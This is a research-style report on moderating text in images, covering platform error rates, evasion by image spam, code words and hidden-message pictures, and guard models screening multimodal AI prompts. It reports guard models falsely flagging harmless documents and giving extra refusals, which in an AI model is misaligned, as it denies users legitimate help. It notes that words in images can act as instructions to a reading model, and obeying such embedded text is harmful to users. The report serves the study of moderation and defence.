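Words in an image can also make it acceptable, and a filter that ignores them will remove too much. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* deals with a picture that a user in Brazil posted to Instagram in October 2020, during the "Pink October" awareness campaign. The picture contained eight captioned photographs of symptoms, five showing uncovered female nipples. Meta's rules allowed such nudity for breast cancer awareness. The user wrote nothing alongside the picture, so all the written explanation was inside it, including the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top left.

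A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The Board found that Meta's automated systems had failed to recognize the words. This could mean that the software did not read them, or that it read them and the nudity classifier did not use them. Meta restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended.

The Board recommended several changes, including:

- better detection of text laid over images
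- human review of appeals against automated removals for nudity
- continuous audits of a representative sample of automated removals
- public figures, for each policy, on automated removals and how many of them human reviewers reversed

In July 2021, Meta deployed an improvement to how Instagram uses text to recognize posts about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the change helped send 2,500 additional posts to human reviewers in one 30-day period in early 2023. Meta would previously have removed these posts automatically. This is an improvement for the people who posted them, though a reviewer could still remove a post.

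Meta continued to make similar mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) describes an educational video that Meta removed from Facebook nine years after a user posted it, although the caption explained that it was about checking for breast cancer. Meta restored the video once the Board raised the case. By then, Meta had given the Board evidence of the improved text detection. Meta said it already did audits of the kind the Board wanted but published nothing to show this, and it declined to guarantee human review of appeals.

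### What Meta and TikTok report

Meta now publishes two figures for wrong removals that sound very different. The first, mentioned earlier, is that wrong removals are less than 0.1% of everything people produced. The second is precision, the share of removals that were correct, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

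The two figures are compatible. If 9% of removals are wrong, and wrong removals make up less than 0.1% of all content, removals must be less than about 1.1% of all content. People produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items in a quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% could still mean more than 100 million mistakes. Meta also disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

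Meta estimates precision by having staff or contractors label samples of content it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* explains that two people may label the same item, that a third settles disagreements, and that the measure covers most but not all enforcement. These samples are much better evidence than appeal counts because they include cases where the user never appealed. The estimate still depends on how Meta interprets its own rules, and labelers could repeat the original reviewer's mistake.

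Changes in labeling can also look like changes in harm. The prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta attributed this to new training and procedures for the people who label the samples. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributed to large language models detecting violations that its earlier systems had missed. Meta had also announced that it would start using AI to measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from the change in measurement.

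TikTok reports higher accuracy than Meta. TikTok (2025) says it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025, with an accuracy of 99.2%. For the second half, Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The two figures may not be comparable, since the second covers only automated decisions, but if both measure the share of decisions that were right, the error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%. The figures also don't establish that TikTok makes fewer mistakes than Meta, because each company applies its own rules and chooses how to check its decisions.

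### Error rates filed under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report on their moderation and gives users a right to challenge it. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the law took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong, so this is not an overall error rate.

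Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) shows that Instagram removed 14.3 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 86% of them automatically. The table covers several policies that often apply to text-in-image content, and the percentages are calculated from Meta's counts.

| Policy | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Restored, as share of appeals | Restored, as share of removals |
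|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 1,702,347 | 364,143 | 215,448 | 59% | 12.7% |
| Dangerous individuals and organizations | 395,163 | 54,840 | 28,663 | 52% | 7.3% |
| Bullying and harassment | 851,416 | 140,573 | 28,834 | 21% | 3.4% |
| Violence and incitement | 795,894 | 107,074 | 19,960 | 19% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 217,371 | 34,975 | 16% | 2.4% |
| All policies | 14,311,501 | 1,494,708 | 559,393 | 37% | 3.9% |

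Some appeals and restorations involve posts that Meta removed in earlier periods, so the percentages are approximate. Even so, the policies behind the breast cancer post and the police cartoon have much higher rates than the policy on hate. Meta's nudity filters may make more mistakes. Reviewers may also find it easier to recognize a harmless nude than to reverse a decision on a joke.

Meta also reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta warns that some restored content did break the rules and that some mistakes are never reversed, so the rate is only a rough guide to accuracy. The sampled precision figures for 2026 imply an error rate of 8% to 9%, about twice as high. Those figures cover a different period and the whole world, but the overturn rate would be expected to be lower than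 the error rate if many people never appeal.

The overturn rate for ordinary content on Instagram was higher in every official EU language than the combined figure of 4.1%, which probably includes accounts and advertisements as well as posts. The rate for ordinary content was 6.1% in Spanish, 6.7% in English, 16.3% in Slovak, 21.3% in Dutch and 22.1% in Danish.

A shortage of reviewers does not clearly explain these differences. Meta had 23 reviewers for Danish and 111 for Dutch, but the two languages had almost the same overturn rate. Maltese had one reviewer and a rate of 9.1%. A high rate could also mean that more people appeal, or that Meta reviews appeals more carefully.

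### The effect of Meta's January 2025 changes

In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and stopped searching proactively for many less serious violations, saying it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%.

Fewer removals probably explain much of this fall in mistakes. If a company makes 75% fewer removals and the same proportion are wrong, it makes 75% fewer wrong removals without becoming more accurate. The Danish document *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by the organization Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by a similar amount, 74%, during 2025. The two figures can't settle the question, because the American one is for mistakes and the European one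 is for moderation.

There was some evidence that the change did harm. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes the first figures after the change, which also included a large drop in removals of hateful posts. Meta attributed part of the increase to an unexplained spike in violations in March.

Meta's hate speech figures from before and after the rule change are especially hard to compare because the new rules permit some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people that the old ones banned. Leaving such a post up no longer counts as a miss in these figures, and removing it is now a mistake.

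### Independent checks

The DSA also allows independent bodies to review disputes. From April 2025 to March 2026, staff at one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, were able to examine the content in roughly 2,900 cases. They compared each decision with the platform's own policies and disagreed with the platform in 59% of these cases (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

About half of these cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The Appeals Centre thought that the platform should have removed 70% of them:

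| Platform | Reported hate speech cases reviewed | Platform wrong to leave post up |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

It also disagreed with 45% of the 77 hate speech removals it reviewed. Platforms therefore make both kinds of mistake under the same policy, and neither loosening nor tightening a filter would fix both.

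These percentages do not show how often platforms leave hate speech up overall, because people brought these cases when they disagreed with the platform. Three civil society groups submitted more than 1,000 of the cases. One of the groups, digiQ, mostly submitted posts in Slovak that Meta and other platforms had left up, and the Appeals Centre agreed with it 84% of the time. Instagram's high overturn rate for Slovak suggests that posts in the language are also wrongly removed.

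Still, Meta sides with users far less often in its own appeals process than the Appeals Centre does. In the first half of 2025, EU users complained 514,515 times that Instagram had left up content they had reported. Meta removed the content in 39,738 of these cases, or 8%. The Appeals Centre disagreed with Instagram in 71% of the cases it reviewed about content left up. It presumably sees stronger cases, because fewer people go that far. But the gap is so large that Meta may also be rejecting many valid complaints, as it did with the Holocaust denial meme.

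*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' EU reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a standard format, with 630 million records of individual decisions in a public EU database. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports contradicted their database records. TikTok sent the database no records on 36 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Such errors are a good reason not to rely on small differences between the platforms' accuracy figures, though they do not prove that those figures are wrong.

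### There is no figure for text in images

None of these error rates is specific to text in images. Meta breaks its figures down by policy and, in the EU, by language and type of action. TikTok's accuracy figures combine different kinds of content, and the Appeals Centre sorts its cases by policy and platform.

Overall precision could be high even if precision on memes were much lower. Suppose 5% of Meta's removals were memes and only 60% of those removals were correct. If 92.6% of all other removals were correct, overall precision would still be 91%. The reading errors and difficult combinations described earlier make lower accuracy on memes plausible, but no public figure confirms it. The Board's cases show that these mistakes happen but can't show how often, because the Board chooses cases that raise important issues.

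The Board's recommendations would not fill this gap either, because the Board asks for error rates by policy or for Holocaust denial as a whole, and those rates would also cover typed posts. Outside researchers cannot fill it from the EU database, because its records contain no images and do not link to particular posts.

Meta could measure this with samples it already collects. When people label removed posts to estimate precision, they could also record whether the image contains readable words and whether the verdict depends on them. If precision were close to 91%, about 3,100 such posts would be enough to estimate it to within about one percentage point. Adding the same questions to the prevalence samples would show how much harmful text-in-image content users still see.

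## How do users adapt, and what happens to detection?

When a platform or email provider blocks something, some of the people who posted it change how they express it. Four kinds of change matter for text-in-image content:

- Moving words from typed text into a picture defeats a filter that checks only typed text.
- Making the words harder for software to read defeats OCR, though people can still read them.
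- Replacing a known term with a coded one defeats a keyword list, and sometimes a classifier, even if the software reads every letter.
- Implying a claim through a familiar meme format defeats a filter that looks for the claim in the words.

Pictures and distorted lettering cause failures of reading, while codes and implied claims cause failures of judging. People often combine them.

### Image spam

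Most email filters of the mid-2000s analyzed typed words, so spammers put their advertisements into attached pictures. According to Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006), this technique was already the first entry in a catalog of spammers' tricks in January 2003, and users of the SpamAssassin filter had been discussing optical character recognition (OCR) since 2002.

Image spam then grew quickly. The anti-spam company IronPort put it at 1% of all spam in 2005 and 21% by July 2006, as reported in *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006). That autumn, another provider told a conference that 20–40% was typical. The security company Marshal reported 48.9% for one week in December, according to Computerworld's *Spammers quick to "captcha" through use of images*. Each company measured its own traffic, so these figures do not form a single series.

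Spammers also defeated exact matching by using software to vary the size, colors, background and fonts of each picture, so filters treated every copy as a new message.

Filter developers turned to OCR. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (2006) proposed extracting the words and passing them to a text classifier, which is essentially what platforms did later. Spammers responded by distorting the lettering, as websites do in CAPTCHAs. *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image* points out that OCR-based filters do not work on deliberately distorted text. Researchers therefore added checks on the look of the image. By April 2007, filter companies were getting better at blocking image spam, and Patrizio (2007) reported in *Spammers Find New Ways Around Filters* that spammers were already moving to another method.

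Email filters could treat distorted text as a sign of spam because a legitimate business has little reason to distort its own advertisement. Platforms lack this advantage because meme makers use odd lettering for fun. In the FBHM tests, models wrongly flagged many harmless memes with such lettering.

### Coded language

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) studies wording that people change so that readers still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to catch it. On current platforms, this is commonly called "algospeak". Earlier researchers collected 70 examples by interviewing content creators about TikTok. People whose harmless posts keep getting removed have as much reason to use algospeak as people spreading hate.

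Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and changed between one and five important words in each. They did this in seven ways, including altered spellings, emoji, paraphrases and code words, which made 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether each version contained misinformation. To compare the methods, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

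detection rate = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − d₀)))

Here d is the number of changed words, k is how steeply detection falls, and d₀ is the value of d at which the model misses half the sentences.

Code words reduced detection the most. For six of the models, d₀ was between 1.7 and 2.7 words. For GPT-4o mini, the paper gives 2.7 in one table and 3.7 in another. Altered spellings had little effect, and six of the seven models still caught most of the sentences after five changes. The researchers expected this because the usual substitutions are so well known that language models recognize them easily. A keyword list would miss many of them, so altered spelling should help users less on platforms that replace such lists with language models.

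The researchers also asked the models to restore the original words. GPT-4o mini restored a single code word in only 40% of cases, but it restored most altered spellings regardless of how many there were. Code words hid the message best but also lost the most meaning. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) models the same tension by giving its simulated users separate strategies for avoiding the rules and for getting their meaning across.

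Fillies and colleagues express the trade-off as a product. If U is the share of readers who understand a post and D is the chance that the filter catches it, then:

reach = U × (1 − D)

Suppose everyone understands plainly worded posts, but a filter catches 90% of them, so they reach 10% of readers. If the filter catches only 20% of coded posts and 40% of readers understand the code, coded posts reach 32% (0.8 × 0.4), so the code is worth using. If the filter caught only half the plain posts, they would reach 50% and the code would be a bad choice. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a better filter for plain wording gives people more reason to use codes. A ban can still reduce a message's reach even if everyone switches to a code, in this case from 100% with no filter to 32%.

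The experiment probably underestimates how well people understand codes, because models stood in for human readers and a researcher invented the code words, whereas members of a community learn its codes over time. It may also overstate how much harm the models missed. A sentence with several words replaced may no longer contain a false claim when read literally, so a model that finds no misinformation in it may be correct. All 20 original sentences were misinformation, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

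The researchers tested only typed English text. When the words are in a picture, OCR has to read them first, and it might misread an unusual spelling that a language model would understand.

### What happened after Meta banned Holocaust denial

An assessment of Holocaust denial on Facebook and Instagram, which the Oversight Board commissioned for its case about the Squidward meme, describes both codes and implied claims. Posts using the term "Holohoax" had declined markedly since Meta banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, as had posts naming a neo-Nazi propaganda film.

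Other forms of denial persisted. Some users replaced vowels with symbols, and others used memes and cartoons to imply that the Holocaust had not happened. Several kinds of antisemitic story used the Squidward meme format. According to the assessment, people often use children's cartoon characters in memes to get past moderation and reach younger audiences. Denial was easier to find and got more interaction on Instagram than on Facebook.

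These findings suggest displacement, in which a ban moves content into other forms instead of removing it. At least some users were trying to avoid enforcement, and a filter that matched only the old terms would have missed their posts. But the Board's decision gives no counts of symbol substitution or implicit memes before and after the ban, so we cannot tell whether they increased. The Squidward meme was already on Instagram a month before the ban, so the ban cannot have prompted it.

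Posts containing "Holohoax" declined, possibly because Meta removed them or because the people who wrote them stopped, switched to other wording or moved elsewhere. The assessment relied mainly on CrowdTangle, a research tool, and covered only public content, so it would have missed a move to private groups or other platforms. A search for the usual spelling would also miss altered spellings.

Measuring displacement would require people to label random samples of posts from before and after the ban, taking into account the words in images. If the total amount of Holocaust denial stayed the same while the old terms disappeared, that would be good evidence that users had switched to other ways of expressing it. If the total fell, the ban probably helped even though some users adapted. Meta had no separate label for Holocaust denial, so it could not make this comparison from its own records.

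Adaptation does not explain every miss either, since the Squidward meme stated its false claims in plain English.

### Pictures with hidden messages

Image generators can now make pictures that look like an ordinary scene up close but show a word or symbol from a distance. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that people had already used such pictures to spread antisemitic and neo-Nazi messages, and tests whether moderation software can detect them.

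The researchers combined 62 hateful messages with 30 harmless scenes to make 1,860 pictures. Three members of the team then checked whether they could see each message, first in the original picture and then in blurred or shrunken versions. The team kept 1,571 pictures. The message was obvious in the original in 1,031 of them and visible only when blurred or shrunken in the other 540. The hidden message was a slur or phrase in 604 pictures and a symbol in 967, so most of the dataset is not strictly text in images.

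Q16, an open-source model and the best of six moderation classifiers, flagged 20.9% of the pictures with hidden words and 24.5% of those with hidden symbols. LLaVA-NeXT, the best of nine vision-language models, flagged 10.2% and 9.0%, respectively.

Even these VLM scores may overstate how well the models detect hidden messages. LLaVA-NeXT reached them only with a long prompt that told it the picture was deceptive and guided it through looking for a pattern. With simpler prompts, it flagged 0.5% of the hidden words. When the researchers asked it to name the hidden message, it got 1.5% of the words and 0.2% of the symbols right. The long prompt may just have made it more likely to flag any picture. Every picture in the main test was hateful, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

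### Did the commercial services claim to detect hate in images?

For comparison, Qu and colleagues also tested images that showed the same messages plainly. Only 23 of these contained slurs or phrases, and several commercial services flagged almost none of them. Some of these services do not claim to detect hate in images, according to their current documentation.

| Classifier | Plain slurs and phrases flagged | Hidden words flagged | Covers hate in images? |
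|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 1 of 23 | 0.8% | No, only in text |
| Google SafeSearch | 0 of 23 | 1.0% | No |
| Microsoft image moderation | 0 of 23 | 0.0% | Depends on the version tested |
| Microsoft multimodal moderation | 5 of 23 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 15 of 23 | 3.3% | No separate hate category |
| Q16 | 16 of 23 | 20.9% | No separate hate category |

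OpenAI's service checks only text for hate, as described earlier. Google's service checks images for adult content, spoofs, medical content, violence and "racy" content, according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*. The services' low scores are a reason not to rely on them to catch written slurs, but they do not show that either service failed at a task its maker had advertised.

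It is unclear which Microsoft image service the researchers tested. Their reference leads to an older service that, according to Microsoft's *Learn image moderation concepts*, checks images for adult and racy content. But the categories they list, including hate, match Microsoft's newer service. They also say the service they tested returns labels such as "very unlikely". Google uses that format, while Microsoft's newer service rates severity with numbers.

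Microsoft's multimodal service is the clearest case of a product falling short. Microsoft's *Harm categories* says the service covers hate in images with text, but the service flagged 5 of the 23 plain messages (22%). Qu and colleagues do not mention turning on its optional OCR when describing their setup. If it was off, that could explain many of the misses.

With only 23 images, the estimates are also very rough. If these were a random sample of such images, detecting 5 would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 10% to 42%, and detecting none would still be compatible with a rate of about 12%. A slur alone on a plain background is an odd test because nothing shows whether someone is using the word or discussing it.

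GPT-4o flagged all 23 plain messages, but the researchers had guaranteed this by keeping only the candidate images that GPT-4o judged hateful. Gemini 2, which was not used to select the images, flagged 87% of the plain messages but only 3.0% of the same messages when they were hidden.

### Why the models missed the hidden messages

The VLMs mostly failed to read the hidden messages. Qu and colleagues made 260 similar pictures that each hid a single digit and asked the models what was hidden. The best model, Gemini 2, got 9.5% right. Identifying a digit requires no judgment about hate, so the models failed because they could not read what was hidden.

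The researchers blame the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into vectors. They examined CLIP's encoder because many of the open-source models they tested use it. When they plotted the pictures' vectors, pictures of the same scene clustered together, whatever message they hid. They then compared each picture's vector with the vectors of two texts, and the description of the scene was closer than the hidden message. Finally, they mapped which parts of a picture CLIP associated with particular words. CLIP picked out the right areas for "truck" and "red bricks", but not for the hidden symbol.

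They suggest three causes. CLIP's training data contained few pictures of this kind, its training captions usually described only the most obvious content, and it cannot squint or step back to see a picture differently, as a person can. This diagnosis is plausible for models that use CLIP but less certain for the commercial models, because outsiders cannot examine their encoders.

The encoders can still recognize a message once the fine detail is gone. Blurring the pictures and then increasing the contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%, without any new training. Describing these steps in a prompt did not help GPT-4o, which flagged only 0.4% of the pictures. *SemVink* (2025) reports the same pattern for 112 pictures with hidden text or objects. The VLMs it tested failed even when told to zoom in or adjust the contrast, but processing the image beforehand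 helped.

### Defences and false alarms

Qu and colleagues report no results for blurring harmless pictures. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) added harmless pictures with hidden digits, and found that a single fixed filter made some hateful messages easier to detect but also caused false alarms. The best fixed filter reached a balanced accuracy of only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed.

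Their own system makes seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one, one with higher contrast and one that emphasizes edges. It compares them with the same seven versions of every message in a library of known slurs and symbols. A small network weights the versions for each picture, and another decides whether the result is hateful. On 1,170 test pictures, the system caught 95.9% of the hateful ones and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. It missed 41 hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones that contained digits.

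This is a large improvement, but a false positive rate of 9.4% is too high for a filter that checks every upload. If one image in 1,000 hid a hateful message, only about 1% of the system's flags would be correct. The false positive rate might be much lower on ordinary photographs, since all the harmless test pictures hid a digit. A platform could also use the system only on images that another check had already flagged.

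The system also depends on its library. A moderator can add a new message without retraining the whole system, but someone has to know about the message first. Chen and Soydaner report that performance drops on unfamiliar families of symbols. Like a matching bank, the library helps a platform catch known harm in a new disguise, but a new code word could still get through.

Qu and colleagues tried a different defence, training a CLIP-based classifier on about 3,000 pictures, half of them harmless. The best version reached 93.8% accuracy and 93.1% precision. The same method reached only 63.7% accuracy when CLIP itself was not retrained. They warn that the dataset may be too small to train a reliable classifier. They also do not say whether they kept the messages in the test pictures out of the training set, so the classifier may have learned to recognize particular messages.

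### Do newer models do better?

Newer VLMs still seem to have a similar weakness. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each of the 300 test images contained two harmless English phrases in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading.

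The table shows how often people and models read a whole phrase correctly. The ranges cover all six models and two prompts.

| Image size | Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, the models read the outlined phrase almost as well as people but almost never read the shaded one. One of the prompts told them there were two phrases and asked them to ignore the outlines when reading the second. Some models then gave a second phrase more often, but it was usually unrelated to the real one. Shrinking the image removed the outlines, and the same models read the shaded phrase nearly every time.

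The models can therefore read soft lettering but seem to prioritize sharp detail when both are present. This fits what Qu and colleagues found with blurred pictures, although the scores are not comparable because one study tested reading and the other mainly tested moderation. The newer models are generally much more capable than GPT-4o, but this did not help them read the shaded text at the larger size.

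A filter could check each image at two sizes and combine the results. İncidelen and colleagues did not test this defence, but their figures suggest that it would recover both phrases in most of these images. It would require more computing, and the same two sizes might not suit other images. In Chen and Soydaner's tests on the *SemVink* pictures, a small VLM found the hidden content in 17.0% of the originals but only 2.7% of the shrunken versions. Using all seven versions of each picture, it succeeded on 98.2%, although they counted a picture as correct if any version produced the right answer.

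İncidelen and colleagues used one style of lettering and checked its legibility with only ten people. They also did not test models released later in 2026, which may do better, especially if they can resize an image before answering.

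## How do input filters judge an image that contains words?

An input filter for a multimodal AI model has to judge the user's request as well as the image, because the same screenshot or innocent photograph can come with a harmless request or a harmful one. Guard models suit this job because they process the image, the user's words and a written policy together. In published tests, however, they still miss many harmful requests, and their scores vary so much between test sets that no single figure describes how good a guard model is.

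### What goes into a guard model and what comes out

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how developers use Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters. The developer's software assembles a prompt with four parts:

- an instruction to check either the user's messages or the AI model's answers
- a list of unsafe categories, such as violent crimes, hate and privacy
- the conversation, including any images
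- a request for a verdict on the last message only

Llama Guard 4 outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories violated. To use it as an input filter, the developer leaves the AI model's answer out of the prompt. For an output filter, the prompt includes both the user's message and the answer, because the message often affects what the answer means.

Llama Guard 4 receives an image as a set of 336 × 336 pixel tiles, followed by a copy of the whole image shrunk to the size of one tile. The tiles should help it read small lettering. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, the previous model shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels. That would shrink 30-pixel-high letters in a phone screenshot 2,400 pixels tall to less than 3 pixels, too small to read.

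Developers can also change the policy. Llama Guard 4 accepts custom categories, and Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA's small guard model, accepts a policy written in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* recommends using those models to classify content against a policy the developer supplies.

Nemotron can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. The reasoning helps people review its decisions but does not always make those decisions more accurate. In Singh and colleagues' tests of custom policies, reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in a scenario about games but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about film.

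Other kinds of filter receive less information. Suppose two people upload the same screenshot of a threatening message. One asks whether to report it to the police, and the other asks for five more messages like it.

| Filter | What it receives | Can it tell the two requests apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | The image | No |
| OCR, then a text filter on the extracted words | The words in the image | No |
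| OCR, then a text filter on the extracted words and the request | The words in the image and the request | Yes, but it cannot see the picture |
| Guard model | The image, the request and a policy | Yes |

A text filter that also receives the request may be good enough for a screenshot of plain text, but it would fail on the skunk meme because the insult depends on the picture.

A VLM can do any of these jobs, depending on its prompt. *Yuvion VL* (2026) describes a model for content safety. One prompt in the paper gives the model a meme, its caption and a definition of hate, and another gives it only an image. Neither prompt includes a user's request, so the model judges the image as a platform would judge a post.

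### Why a prompt is different from a post

A platform removes a hateful meme to stop other people from seeing it. Someone who sends the same meme to an AI model may want the model to explain it, translate the caption or write a complaint about it. Llama Guard 4's definition of hate, which NVIDIA reproduces, covers responses that demean or dehumanize people for characteristics such as race or religion, so it does not cover an explanation of why a meme is racist. A classifier trained on the Hateful Memes dataset would probably flag the meme anyway, because it learned to judge the meme without considering the request.

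The right rule also depends on the product. The monitor that checks inputs to OpenAI's image generator might block a user's request to paint over the slur in an uploaded hateful meme, depending on how OpenAI words its policy.

The harm can also lie in the request. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI model offers advice on recording in a cinema. The advice could help someone illegally copy a film, even though a picture of a cinema breaks no platform's rules. Words in an image can also act as instructions to the model that reads them.

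Some prompts are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Meta's example is the question "how do I buy this" with a picture of several objects, some of them presumably illegal to buy. The filter cannot know which object the user means. Once the AI model has answered, the answer usually settles the question. Meta gives this as the reason why Llama Guard 3 Vision, which it released in 2024, did much better on responses than on prompts:

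| Model | Task | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompts | 62.3% | 5.2% | 89.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Responses | 91.6% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | Prompts | 84.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | Responses | 78.8% | 24.3% | 57.9% |

GPT-4o caught more of the harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 Vision but also flagged almost half the harmless ones. Meta gave GPT-4o the list of categories but didn't train it on them, so the comparison favors Meta's model. The figures imply that about 41% of the test prompts were harmful. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, Llama Guard 3 Vision's precision on prompts would fall from 89% to about 1%.

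A missed prompt is less serious than a missed post in one respect, because an AI model can still refuse a harmful prompt, while a harmful post that gets past a platform's filter is immediately visible. Suppose an input filter catches 62% of harmful prompts, and the model gives a harmful answer to 10% of those it misses. Then 3.8% of harmful prompts would produce a harmful answer. In practice, the share could be higher, because the model may fail on the same images as the filter.

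Meta's advice on Llama Guard 4 reflects this trade-off. An input filter stops unsafe content before the model starts generating an answer. An output filter lets the model try to respond safely and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also caused more refusals.

### Llama Guard 4's published scores

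NVIDIA's page also reports Meta's test results for Llama Guard 4. All of them are for output filtering, so they measure how well the model judges answers to prompts with images, not how well it judges the prompts themselves.

| Type of prompt | Recall | False positive rate | Change in recall from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 points |
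| One image | 41% | 9% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | +20 points |

The table on NVIDIA's page has no row labels, so the labels here follow the order in which the accompanying text lists the four types. The 20-point gain in the last row supports this order, because Meta gave the older model only the final image when a prompt contained several.

With one image, Llama Guard 4 missed 59% of the unsafe answers, compared with 31% for English text. One possible reason is its training data, which had about three text-only examples for every example with an image. But images alone cannot explain the gap, because the miss rate was 20 points lower with several images than with one. The test sets probably contained different kinds of requests.

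These figures do not show how well Llama Guard 4 detects hateful memes. Each averages 13 categories with equal weight, so hate counts for a thirteenth of the score, alongside topics like defamation and unlicensed medical advice. Meta also does not say how many of the images contained words.

The scores depend heavily on the test set. If recall with one image rose by 10 points to 41%, then Llama Guard 3 Vision's recall on the same test was about 31%. A year earlier, Meta had reported 91.6% for that model on responses to prompts with images. Both tests were Meta's own and covered nearly the same categories. Either figure alone would mislead a developer about what the model can do.

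### Nemotron 3.5 and false alarms on documents

Singh and colleagues tested Nemotron on two public sets of prompts that combine text and images. In one of them, MM-SafetyBench, many of the images contain written words. The table gives F1 scores for unsafe prompts.

| Model | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
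| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Nemotron averages 0.81 across the two sets. NVIDIA built it by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google that averages 0.68, so the training helped. Even without that training, Gemma did about as well as Llama Guard 4 or better, with a third as many parameters.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama Guard 4. Meta says the model does not support AI-generated images, and MM-SafetyBench includes many of them. Each company also trains its guard model on its own policy, so a model can lose points for correctly following that policy. Meta leaves competitors out of its own results for this reason.

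A score of 0.71 on MM-SafetyBench still allows for many misses. If every prompt in that set is unsafe, no flag can be wrong and precision is 100%, so recall (R) follows from F1:

R = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.71 / 1.29 = 55%

Singh and colleagues also measured false alarms, using images from three collections of ordinary questions about pictures and treating every example as safe.

| Collection | Contents | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
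|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Questions from many academic subjects | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| DocVQA | Documents | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| AI2D | Educational diagrams | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If users uploaded 100,000 harmless documents like these, Nemotron would flag about 6,000 and Llama Guard 4 about 1,500.

Singh and colleagues suggest that documents can resemble private information. This is plausible, since forms and letters often contain names and addresses, and personal information is one of Nemotron's unsafe categories. The risk can also differ between a post and a prompt. Publishing someone else's tax form could do harm, while a person who sends their own form to an AI model probably wants help filling it in.

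NVIDIA had included harmless documents, charts and diagrams in Nemotron's training data to reduce unnecessary refusals, and Singh and colleagues want to add more. They give no separate figure for screenshots. Nemotron accepts only one image at a time, so a user could not submit a long document in one piece.

Llama Guard 4 flagged few of the documents, but in the same researchers' tests it missed more harm and flagged twice as many of the academic questions, so it is not the better filter overall. A company whose users mostly upload invoices might still prefer it.

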